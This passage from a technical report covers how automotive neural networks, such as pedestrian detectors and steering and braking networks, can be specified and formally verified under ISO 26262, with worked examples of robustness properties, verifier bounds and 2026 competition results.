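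About 2,000 people viewed images for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one contained a car. The images were altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness, and *t* was the degradation at which people's performance dropped significantly. For accuracy under frost, *t* was 0.84 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose images have much lower resolution. A carmaker would therefore have to repeat the measurement for its own cameras and roads.

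None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the statistical test was very demanding. One network, ResNet50, scored 99.53% on original images and 99.08% on images with added noise. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.61 percentage points, and the test adds a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations, or about one point. To pass, ResNet50 would have had to score about one point higher on noisy images than on original ones, which would have put it above 100%. The test used batches of 50 images, and larger batches would shrink the margin.

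The measured differences are more informative than the pass mark. Every classifier was less accurate on altered images, by up to about half a percentage point on ImageNet and up to eight on CIFAR-10.

These requirements limit how much a network's performance may fall but set no minimum for it. In a small worked example by Hu and colleagues, a network recognises only one image in three both before and after a change in brightness, yet meets the accuracy requirement. A network that always answered "no car" could meet both requirements. A team would therefore need to set a separate minimum for accuracy, measured against labels that people supplied. The requirements also concern averages over many images, so a network could stop recognising a particular car under light frost and still comply. The thresholds come from an experiment on recognising cars, so they don't apply to finding pedestrians.

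Still, a human-performance requirement gives engineers a justified range of conditions to test. Without it, they would have to choose how much frost is reasonable.

### Requirements on the data

Salay and Czarnecki would change Part 6 so that a team could replace a complete specification with the strongest partial specification it can state, plus requirements for the data used in training, validation and testing. Reviewers would check that the two together adequately cover the possible inputs. The data should contain a larger share of high-risk situations than ordinary traffic does, so that the error rate is lower where mistakes are most dangerous.

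ISO/IEC links such requirements to the hazard analysis. Developers should check that each safety-relevant scenario has data, that the test data cover its reasonable variations, and that the examples are numerous and diverse enough. They should also check that the network's results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together.

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes ways to measure some of these conditions for pedestrian detection. It identifies night scenes by mean brightness and the share of dark pixels, distant pedestrians by the height of the box around them, and dense crowds by the number of detected persons. A program can calculate brightness from the pixels alone, but the crowd measure requires a person or a detector to find the people first. If the detector under test supplies the count, a dense crowd that it misses will not be identified as one.

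The labels need requirements as well. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes templates for instructing the people who label images, with separate rules for common cases, edge cases and cases to exclude. Such rules must specify, for example, whether a pedestrian's reflection counts as a pedestrian.

These labelling instructions may be the closest thing a project has to a written definition of "pedestrian". They can use words such as "leg" because their readers know what a leg is, but the network receives only the resulting labels. Peng and colleagues compared their templates with 18 known types of labelling error and tried them on one automotive case, which they describe as a preliminary evaluation.

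Current practice seems to fall short of a clear specification. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of labelling for automated driving, describes labelling requirements as poorly defined, although they directly shape what a network learns. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) adds that safety validation is difficult to keep aligned with new risks as standards and data change.

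Even perfect data requirements would constrain only the data, not the function learned from them. ISO/IEC acknowledges that training on a well-designed data set may not produce the intended behaviour.

### Tracing one requirement

Consider "detect pedestrians within 10 metres" for a car driving at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. Suppose the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². It travels 3 metres before braking and 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres while braking, so it stops after 9.25 metres. A reviewer can check this calculation and trace the 10 metres back to the goal of not hitting anyone. The lower levels are harder to trace:

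| Level | Content | What a reviewer can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | Do not hit a pedestrian | Hazard analysis |
| Software requirement | Detect pedestrians within 10 metres | Stopping distance |
| Unit specification | Which images show a pedestrian | No complete definition |
| Data requirements | Children, wheelchair users, darkness, partly hidden people | Hazard analysis, for the situations it lists |
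| Labels | A box around each pedestrian | Labelling instructions |
| Parameters | Weights and biases | No requirement for any individual value |
| Test results | Detections on held-back images | Labels on those images |

Traceability first fails at the unit specification. Engineers can refine the distance further because it has a physical meaning, but they have no complete definition of "pedestrian" to pass on to the unit. Data requirements and labelling instructions partly make up for the missing definition. For example, a reviewer can confirm that the data include wheelchair users at 8 metres and that annotators drew boxes around them.

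The second break comes between the labels and the parameters. Because the parameters have no individual meaning, a reviewer cannot find where the network implements the wheelchair requirement. The team can only test the finished network on more images of wheelchair users.

Those tests have to match the requirement, and common benchmarks may not. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) criticises the usual practice of scoring detectors on a "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons data set. It argues that a realistic evaluation should concentrate on pedestrians near the vehicle and must include someone standing directly in front of it. A good benchmark score could therefore be poor evidence for the 10-metre requirement.

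A team can correct this by selecting test images of pedestrians within 10 metres. If the network then finds 9,990 out of 10,000, the team knows its detection rate on those images. To conclude anything about other pedestrians, the team must argue that the images represent the pedestrians the car will encounter. The requirement also allows no misses, and the network missed 10.

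## Which formal properties can be stated for an automotive network?

A team that cannot define the correct output for every input can often still rule out some outputs. For example, an object as tall as a house is not a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki list several kinds of constraint that could go into such a partial specification. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) provides a list drawn from research on neural networks in general, which overlaps a good deal with theirs.

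### Conditions on one input and its output

The most general form combines a precondition P on the input with a postcondition Q on the output:

for every input x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

Here f is the network, and the arrow means that if the left side holds, the right side must hold. For an adaptive cruise control network, a team might require that if the gap to the car ahead is under 10 metres and shrinking, the requested acceleration is not positive. This specification is partial, because any amount of braking satisfies it, including an emergency stop.

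For a classifier that answers yes or no, engineers can use sufficient and necessary conditions:

sufficient: C(x) ⇒ f(x) = yes

necessary: f(x) = yes ⇒ C(x)

Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition for a pedestrian is the list of body parts discussed earlier. Their necessary condition is that the object is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. A program can measure height with a laser sensor without identifying a leg, so this condition mostly avoids the grounding problem. Salay and Czarnecki consider the condition only very likely to hold, and a person carrying a ladder upright might measure more than 8 feet.

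These conditions catch opposite mistakes. A network violates the height limit when it reports a lorry or a lamp post as a pedestrian, which could cause needless braking. It violates the sufficient condition when it misses a person. The height limit is therefore easy to check but gives no protection against missed pedestrians, and a network that never reported a pedestrian would meet it perfectly. (Salay and Czarnecki do suggest a fallback that treats every object under 8 feet as a pedestrian when the network is unsure.)

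Context can supply further conditions. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road and cannot be in a shop window, where a human figure may be a mannequin. A program that checks these conditions needs the locations of the road and the shop windows, which another network may have to provide.

### Comparing two inputs

Some properties require only that two answers agree, so nobody has to know the right answer. Invariance means that a change g to the input should not affect the output, and equivariance means that it should affect the output in a particular way, g′:

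invariance: f(g(x)) = f(x)

equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

A network that detects whether an image contains a pedestrian should give the same output if the scene moves one pixel to the right. A network that draws boxes around pedestrians should move its boxes one pixel to the right too. Either network could satisfy its requirement and still miss the same person before and after the shift.

Salay and Czarnecki also mention invariance to snow, lighting and season, for which g is no longer a simple operation on pixels. They point to generative networks that can add snow to a picture, but a property defined using such a network depends on how realistic the generated snow is.

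Local robustness is the special case in which g can be any sufficiently small change to one particular input x:

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

For instance, x might be a photograph of a stop sign, and ε might allow each pixel to change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. According to *Vehicle* (2022), a paper on linking network verifiers to proof software, most work with network verifiers has concerned robustness, probably because engineers can write the formula without knowing anything about road signs. But fog changes pixels by far more than two levels, and a network that is robust around one photograph may not be robust around another.

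Extending the formula to every possible x would make it useless for a classifier, because a picture of a pedestrian can be turned into a picture of an empty road in steps smaller than ε, and the formula would require the label to stay the same at every step. The invariance formula has the same flaw if engineers apply it without limits, since repeated shifts to the right eventually push the pedestrian out of the picture. Seshia and colleagues' global version requires similar outputs rather than identical ones, which suits networks that output a number, such as a steering angle.

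Monotonicity requires the output to follow the order of the inputs:

x₁ ≤ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

In cruise control, a larger gap to the car ahead should never lead to harder braking if all speeds stay the same. This property, called monotonicity, is not sufficient on its own, because a network that always braked fully would satisfy it, but it can make other properties much easier to check. If the requested acceleration never falls as the gap grows, then an upper limit on acceleration that holds at a gap of 10 metres also holds at every smaller gap. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) applies this idea to whole systems, replacing checks over continuous ranges with a finite number of checks at boundaries. The method certified a traffic-flow model with 1,000 state variables.

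Seshia and colleagues distinguish properties that a single run can violate from those that require comparing runs. Monotonicity, invariance and global robustness all require a pair of runs. A log of ordinary driving will rarely contain two moments that differ only in the gap to the vehicle ahead, so a tester has to construct the second input.

### Ranges, changes over time and probabilities

An output range is the simplest property of all:

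for every permitted x: a ≤ f(x) ≤ b

A network that estimates a battery's charge should always output a value between 0% and 100%. One line of code that clamps the output to this range guarantees the property, however inaccurate the estimate is.

Limits from physics rule out more outputs. *MixNet* (Karle, Török and colleagues, 2022) presents a network that predicts the paths of rival cars in autonomous racing and can output only a restricted set of paths. The Technical University of Munich used it on its car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge 2021. *Flash* (2022) presents a system for highway traffic whose predictions always respect limits on how vehicles can move. Requiring physical plausibility excludes a prediction that a car will jump sideways, but it doesn't exclude a wrong prediction about whether a car ahead will change lanes, because staying in the lane and leaving it can both be plausible.

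Other constraints apply to successive outputs:

|y(t + Δt) − y(t)| ≤ r · Δt

Here, y is the output, and r is the fastest rate at which the real quantity can change. If a 200 ampere-hour battery supplies 100 amperes for 36 seconds, it loses 1 ampere-hour, or 0.5% of its capacity. An estimate that drops by 5 percentage points in that time must be wrong at the start, at the end or both. For classifications, a team could require that a tracked object keep its class. This requirement would have exposed the changing classifications in the fatal crash described earlier, but not an error that consistently misclassified the pedestrian as a bicycle.

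Engineers can write longer requirements of this kind in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Seshia and colleagues give an example for automatic emergency braking:

always: car is moving ⇒ distance(car, obstacle) > Δ

This requirement applies to the whole vehicle, not to the network that finds obstacles. Seshia and colleagues consider such requirements far easier to write than a specification for perception, but a requirement on the vehicle still does not specify what the network must do. Their earlier method could narrow down which images to search for dangerous mistakes, but it did not produce a specification that the network had to meet.

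A probabilistic constraint permits some violations:

P[Q(x, f(x))] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from a distribution D

A team might require a network to detect at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 10 metres. A network could meet this requirement even if every pedestrian it missed used a wheelchair. The detection rate also depends on D, the mix of situations the car will meet. Seshia and colleagues count assumptions about D as specifications too.

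Salay and Czarnecki give a different example, pedestrian heights, which follow a known distribution. A detector that reported hardly anyone under 1.2 metres in a year of city driving would probably be missing children, although each detection might be correct. Strictly speaking, this constraint does not meet their own definition of a partial specification, which every input-output pair must satisfy.

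### The highway motion predictor

All of these properties are easier to state when each input is a quantity with a meaning, such as a gap, a speed or a battery current. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) concerns an automotive network outside camera perception. The clearest driving example is a network that suggests how a car should move on a motorway, studied in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017).

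The network has 84 inputs, which describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over sideways velocities and forward accelerations. This distribution is a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves.

The network should not suggest moving into a lane when a vehicle is alongside. The paper's abstract describes this property for a vehicle on the right, but the experiment tested the left:

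vehicle on the left ⇒ mean leftward velocity ≤ v_max

The precondition restricts a few of the 84 numbers, so verification software can use it directly. Cheng and colleagues checked that the training data contained no examples of the dangerous manoeuvre. They then trained networks of different sizes on the same data and calculated the highest leftward velocity that each could suggest when a vehicle was on the left. The sizes below are apparently layers × neurons per layer.

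| Size | Highest leftward velocity (m/s) | Calculation time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | Not found before the time limit | – |
| 4 × 60 | Proved never above 3 | 3.1 hours |

Cheng and colleagues report that not all of the networks could guarantee the safety property, which surprised them. Which ones pass depends on v_max. Only the two smallest would pass with a limit of 1 m/s, and all six would with 3 m/s.

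Two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, driving side by side in the middle of 3.5-metre lanes are 1.7 metres apart. If one moves towards the other at 0.47 m/s, they touch after 3.6 seconds, which may be long enough for a driver or another system to react. At 2.11 m/s they touch after 0.8 seconds, and at 3 m/s after less than 0.6. So although the proof for the largest network is mathematically sound, it gives little protection.

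The table also weakens the case for relying only on data requirements. All the networks were trained on the same checked data, yet their highest velocities differed by a factor of at least 4.5.

Even a low v_max would not rule out every unsafe suggestion. If the limit applies to the mean of the whole mixture, a network could put 70% of the weight on staying in lane and 30% on moving left at 2 m/s, and the mean would be only 0.6 m/s. More importantly, the network gets its information about the vehicle on the left from other parts of the car. If the perception system misses that vehicle, the precondition is false, and the property allows any suggestion.

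### When the inputs are pixels

Even the precondition of a property is hard to state for a network that reads images, because no single pixel corresponds to "vehicle on the left". Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, encountered this problem with a network that Audi had developed. The network uses camera images to compute the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. One desired property was that it should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The postcondition is a simple inequality on the outputs, but it is impractical to write "the road bends strongly to the right" as a constraint on pixels.

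The team therefore trained a second network, h, to recognise right bends from values in the first network's late layers. The property became:

h(x) = 1 ⇒ f(x) does not steer far left

The team proved this property under certain conditions. It could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend, and suspected that the network itself was the main reason. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the second network did hardly better than chance, probably because the late layers of the first network had discarded information about other vehicles that it did not need to compute its output. The precondition that was simplest to state for the motorway predictor was therefore practically unavailable here.

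One condition is that the second network recognises right bends perfectly. If it does not, Cheng and colleagues offer a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend that the second network misses. Suppose one image in ten shows a right bend and the second network misses 2% of these. Then γ is 0.002, and the guarantee holds with probability 99.8%. However, this figure includes all the images without a right bend, for which the property requires nothing. The guarantee does not cover 2% of the images that show a right bend.

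The proof also assumes that the values in the late layers stay within the region that the training images produced. Those images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, so the car would have to check this assumption as it drives.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoided a second network by constructing the set of images directly. They trained small steering networks in a driving simulator, which can show the same place from the same camera position in clear weather and in fog. They then blended the two images:

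x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

The precondition now has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixels. Local robustness would not have worked, because an ε large enough to include a night image would also include images no camera could take.

The postcondition comes from the width of the lane. A car 2.164 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. At 8.94 m/s, a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up this margin in 1.85 seconds, the reaction time the team had fitted to earlier simulated drives. The property limits the average steering deviation along the route to this angle. A reviewer can trace the limit to the goal of staying in the lane, the kind of link the V-model needs.

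On a simulated city road, the average deviation of a network trained only in clear weather was 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 1.01 of it at fog strength s = 0.41. The simulated car left its lane on every lap in full fog. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate fog strengths, but this explanation is doubtful because the average deviation in full fog was within the limit. The property seems not to have captured the failure, perhaps because the average hid a dangerous stretch of road.

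A blend also does not necessarily look like real thin fog. The team tried a physical model of fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog. The method did not work for simulated rain, which has a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent.

### Properties over human concepts

Another approach is to write the property in words and let a trained model connect the words to the image. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that scores how well a picture matches a text. One of their properties is:

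predict(x, truck) ⇒ strength(x, wheels) > strength(x, ears)

A formal property can require that, whenever a classifier labels an image as a truck, its internal representation is closer to the concept "wheels" than to "ears". Researchers formulated 522 comparisons like this for a classifier with ten classes, including trucks, cars and dogs. To measure how close the internal representation is to each concept, they trained a linear map from it to CLIP's representation. They then only had to check the classifier's last layer, which took a few seconds per property. A classifier that satisfies the truck property could still label a car as a truck, since cars have wheels too.

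In the position paper *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) stated two rules for traffic signs:

red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign

not octagonal ⇒ not stop sign

They criticise CLIP because it can be imprecise about shapes that look alike, such as circles and octagons. Their alternative is to train a small linear detector for each concept on labelled images and attach it to an inner layer of the network. The second rule seems obvious but can give the wrong result. If a branch hides half of a stop sign, the visible part may not be octagonal, and a network that followed the rule would have to ignore the sign.

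Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a longer paper with the same main title. They searched for small image changes that broke such rules and retrained networks on the altered images. In one experiment, they pasted coloured rectangles into pictures of German traffic signs, so that networks could learn to recognise the rectangle instead of the sign. Retraining on the rule-breaking images raised one network's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 0.30 to 0.88. Retraining on conventional altered images, chosen without rules, raised it to 0.86. The difference between the two final scores is smaller than the variation between training runs, so most of the benefit came from retraining on altered images of either kind.

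Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, replaced words with reference images. An encoder network turns the current image and the reference images into lists of numbers. A concept counts as present if the distance between the lists is below a threshold. Engineers can then combine concepts into properties using "always" and "until". In one example, the concept "not holding an object" must always be present for a robot, and the threshold is 0.409. The distances for four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the fourth image violates the property.

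Kapoor and colleagues argue that separate concept detectors are brittle and that engineers may need a new one for each new concept. Their method still relies on a trained encoder, and somebody must choose the references and calibrate the threshold. They tested it on robot tasks, not on driving.

The main objection to all these methods is that the concept detector is an unverified network. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the detector's interpretation of each concept. They checked statistically that the concepts behaved sensibly on test images, but also found images for which the map to CLIP failed.

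One of these images shows a plane that the classifier labelled as a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it processed the image directly, but it also labelled it a ship when it received the classifier's representation through the map. The class and the concepts come from the same representation, so a mistake there can affect both in the same way. The classifier could then satisfy a property linking ships to ship-like concepts even when the image shows a plane.

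Such mistakes may be common. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* that the internal representation was at fault in about 40% of a similar classifier's errors on ordinary images and about 90% of its errors on images deliberately altered to fool it.

A concept detector can also make a rule meaningless by failing to respond. If it never reports an octagon, the rule "red and octagonal means stop sign" holds for every image, however the network classifies stop signs. Dankworth and colleagues warn that a network can therefore show high compliance while relying on shortcuts. When the rule is violated, either the concept detector or the sign classifier may be wrong.

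To rely on the stop-sign rules, a carmaker would need test images for "red" and "octagonal" as well as for stop signs, including faded and snow-covered signs. "Octagonal" is easier to define than "pedestrian", so people could label those images consistently. But the detectors' error rates would be statistical estimates, and they would limit what a proof could establish, as γ does for the Audi network.

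## Can formal verification of a network meet the ASIL C and D recommendation?

Once engineers have written down a property, they can try to prove it with a program called a network verifier. At ASIL C and D, Part 6 recommends formal verification of software units (+) and highly recommends semi-formal verification (++) (2018, Table 7). A team does not have to use either method, so the practical question is what a proof would contribute.

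Part 1 of the standard defines formal verification as proving an element correct against a formal specification of its required behaviour. The requirement that refers to Table 7 is broader, because the team must show that the unit meets its safety requirements.

A network verifier has a narrower task. It tries to determine whether every input in a given region leads a trained network to an output that meets a given condition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between such programs. In the contest, an "instance" consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A verifier can settle an instance with a proof or with a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. Otherwise it stops without an answer or runs out of time.

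### A braking network with two neurons

Consider a network small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are the car's speed, x₁, and the closing speed, x₂, which is how fast the gap to an obstacle is shrinking. Both are scaled so that 1 is the highest value. The output is the acceleration:

a = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the function described earlier that replaces negative numbers with zero. The property is that the car must brake firmly when the closing speed is high:

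0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0.6 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 ⇒ a ≤ −0.5

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries only a lowest and a highest possible value through the network. ReLU(x₁) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) lies between 0.6 and 2, so the method bounds their difference, *a*, between 0 − 2 = −2 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Since 0.4 is greater than −0.5, this does not prove the property.

It does not refute the property either. Reaching 0.4 would require x₁ to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second, which is impossible. Interval bounds do not capture that both terms contain the same x₁.

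Linear bound propagation keeps this information by expressing each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs. Neither ReLU can receive a negative number in this region, so both are "active" and pass their inputs on unchanged. The formula becomes a = x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) = −x₂. Because x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1, a lies in [−1, −0.6], which proves the property with a margin of 0.1.

Most networks also contain ReLUs that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. No single linear formula describes such a ReLU, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If its input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then:

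αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

For z between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this line gives 0.5, although the ReLU outputs 0. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, and they grow with the size of the region. Among the small steering networks described earlier, Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons. But the calculated range is never too narrow, so a proof based on it is still valid.

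### Dividing the problem

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the region and bounds each part separately. The verifier sets aside the parts where the property holds and divides the others again.

Even interval bounds can prove the braking property this way. On a piece of the x₁ range with width w, their upper limit for *a* is w − 0.6. After three halvings, w is 0.125 and the limit is −0.475, which is still too high. A fourth halving lowers the limit to −0.5375, which proves the property but requires 16 pieces, whereas linear bounds needed only one.

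Ghalan and colleagues used linear bounds and divided the range of fog, night or low-sun strength into 16 pieces at each position on the road. With four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted steering deviation. Dividing the range more finely helped more than using a more elaborate bounding method. This division was practical because strength was the only variable. An image with thousands of pixels has too many dimensions to divide this way, so verifiers for image networks usually split on the ReLUs instead.

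Splitting a ReLU produces two cases, active and inactive, and the formula is exact in each. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on this idea in 2017. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex as the first SMT solver (a solver that combines logic with arithmetic) designed for deep networks.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfies the network's equations, the input limits and the negation of the property, here a > −0.5. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the relation between each ReLU's input and output. Then it repairs the ReLUs whose values do not match, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. If every case leads to a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds.

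Suppose the team extends the braking region to reversing, so that x₁ runs from −1 to 1. There are now four cases:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Formula for *a* | Can *a* exceed −0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | −x₂ | No, it is at most −0.6 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ | This case cannot occur |
| Inactive | Active | −(x₁ + x₂) | Yes |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | Yes |

For example, x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.6 give a = −0.1, so the network barely brakes when the car reverses towards something. The earlier proof was correct, but it covered only forward driving.

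The number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of them because bounds often show that a ReLU stays active or stays inactive throughout a small region. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best current tools combine branch and bound with linear bounds calculated on graphics processors.

### How large a network and how large a region

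Reluplex was first used on networks with 300 ReLUs from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Those checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. It proved all 18 instances for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but ten of its answers elsewhere in the contest were marked incorrect or unsupported.) The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed.

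The size of the region often matters more. One benchmark in the contest concerns indoor robots whose cameras move slightly, for instance by 0.01 millimetres. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 instances, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 0.01 millimetres in a millionth of a second.

Results for road images were mixed. Another benchmark used three networks that recognise German traffic signs and allowed each pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness levels. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any. Better verifiers would not help much, because most of the properties are false. α,β-CROWN did better on an object detector, proving 66 of 72 instances. However, the detector's developers had replaced most of the YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one that takes 52 by 52 pixel images. The property also required only that at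 least one box still identify the same object.

Networks with few inputs are much easier to cover. The cersyve benchmark contains control tasks with two to six inputs, and its properties apply to every permitted state. Three verifiers settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. A carmaker could reasonably aim for the same coverage with a small cruise control network, but not with a camera network.

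### Semi-formal verification as a search for failures

Part 1 defines semi-formal verification as verification based on a description in semi-formal notation, such as diagrams in UML, a common software modelling language. Semi-formal notation has fixed rules for how to write it but may leave some of its meaning open. Salay and Czarnecki use the term "semi-formal verification" more loosely, for combining formal techniques with others such as testing. For neural networks, they consider it promising to use falsification, an efficient search for inputs that produce a wrong output.

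The usual search follows the network's gradient, much as training does, but changes the inputs instead of the parameters. In the extended braking example, suppose the search starts at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, where *a* is −0.8. Both ReLUs are active, so only a lower x₂ raises *a*. The search reduces x₂ to its limit of 0.6, where *a* is −0.6. Small changes to x₁ have no effect there, so the search stops without finding the failure.

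A second search starts at x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = 0.8, where the first ReLU is now inactive and lowering either input raises *a*. One step to x₁ = −0.4 and x₂ = 0.6 gives *a* = −0.2, which breaks the property. Because the result depends on the starting point, testers usually repeat the search from many starting points.

Finding failures is evidently much easier than proving there are none. In the contest, a deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple ran a gradient search and then made one attempt at a proof with linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs.

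An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a property holds, though. In a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from gradient searches, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 pairs of network and property, while SuperSimple found none. A team that relied on gradient search alone would have missed all 45 violations.

AbsInt, which sells analysis tools, recommends static verification of ordinary code before testing, so that testers can concentrate on what the analysis has not established. Several network verifiers instead search for counterexamples before attempting a proof, because finding one quickly makes the proof attempt unnecessary. Either order can produce the same evidence, provided the team records which properties it proved and which it did not prove but found no counterexample to.

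Testers can use a simulator to extend the search for failures from the network to the whole car. They can vary the weather, traffic and road, measure how close each simulated drive comes to violating a safety goal, and use the result to choose the next drive. This can expose failures that depend on the combined effect of successive outputs, which a proof about one input at a time does not cover.

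Formal results can also help engineers choose which test drives to run. On the simulated city road, Ghalan and colleagues calculated that the network trained only in clear weather deviated by 0.37 times its limit in full-strength low sun, but by 1.87 times its limit at a strength of 0.60. A drive at 0.60 is an obvious next test, and the team plans further simulation at intermediate strengths.

Some counterexamples are unrealistic. A network trained in all four conditions stayed in its lane on every simulated lap, but the same team could not prove the property for it in fog or at night. The property allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to change independently at each of 133 positions. The deviation exceeded the limit, by about a fifth, only when the strength varied along the road in an unfavourable pattern. The simulator cannot produce that pattern, and it is unclear how often it would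 occur on a real road.

This kind of search can reasonably count towards the semi-formal verification row if the team derives it from a suitable description of the requirement, such as a state diagram of when the car must brake. Random driving in a simulator is ordinary testing, so the row's ++ rating does not apply to it.

### Whether the verifier itself is right

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, because a verifier that wrongly reports a proof could leave a fault undetected. Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires teams to assess their confidence in tools whose errors could have this effect.

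Eight of the 13 tools in the contest's main track had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. Even α,β-CROWN had one. These totals combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples. Faulty counterexamples are less dangerous than false proofs because a team can run the network on the reported input and see whether it fails.

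A subtler problem is that many verification methods treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 instances and refuted the other 16. Another verifier, PyRAT, refuted 17, so it must have refuted at least one instance that α,β-CROWN proved. The organisers penalised neither tool, probably because they accept a counterexample whose output is within 0.0001 of breaking the property, without treating an opposing proof as wrong.

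The linear proof of the braking property leaves a margin of 0.1, far larger than the error ordinary rounding could introduce in such a small network. If the car runs a version of the network with its parameters rounded to 8-bit integers, the error can be much larger, so the team should verify that version.

Another remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require verifiers to output checkable proofs. A small, separate checking program would be easier to assess than the verifier, and how the verifier was developed would matter less. Vibecheck, which came second in the contest, was written over two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers marked none of its main-track answers as incorrect.

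### Does a bounded proof count?

According to ISO/IEC, formal proof is "hardly possible" for a whole AI application because the executable code is so large that formal analysis works only for portions of it.

The conclusion is sound for a complete system, which includes large libraries, drivers and other software around the network. The reason applies less well to the network itself, because its inference code can be a few loops and the difficulty of a proof depends on the ReLUs and the input region. A better reason is the missing specification discussed earlier, which no verifier could make up for. ISO/IEC also identifies the lack of a specification as a significant problem for verification.

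Salay and Czarnecki interpret the row more favourably, as requiring a proof that the partial specification follows from the trained model. On this reading, proving a property over a bounded region counts as applying the method, although they do not specify how large the region must be. Ghalan and colleagues also regard formal results as possible evidence in a safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, but not as a substitute for one.

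These positions are compatible if the table row for formal verification is distinguished from the requirement behind it. Part 6 does not require a team to prove everything about a unit before listing formal verification among its methods. NVIDIA combines formal verification with other methods for conventional code, and a network team can do the same. Refusing to count a bounded proof would hold networks to a stricter rule than conventional programs.

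Salay and Czarnecki mention a solver by Katz and colleagues under static code analysis, which the 2018 edition highly recommends at every ASIL. Listing a proof from that solver there instead of under formal verification would change the method's rating at ASIL C and D from "+" to "++", but it would add no evidence.

What the proof contributes to the requirement behind Table 7 is more limited:

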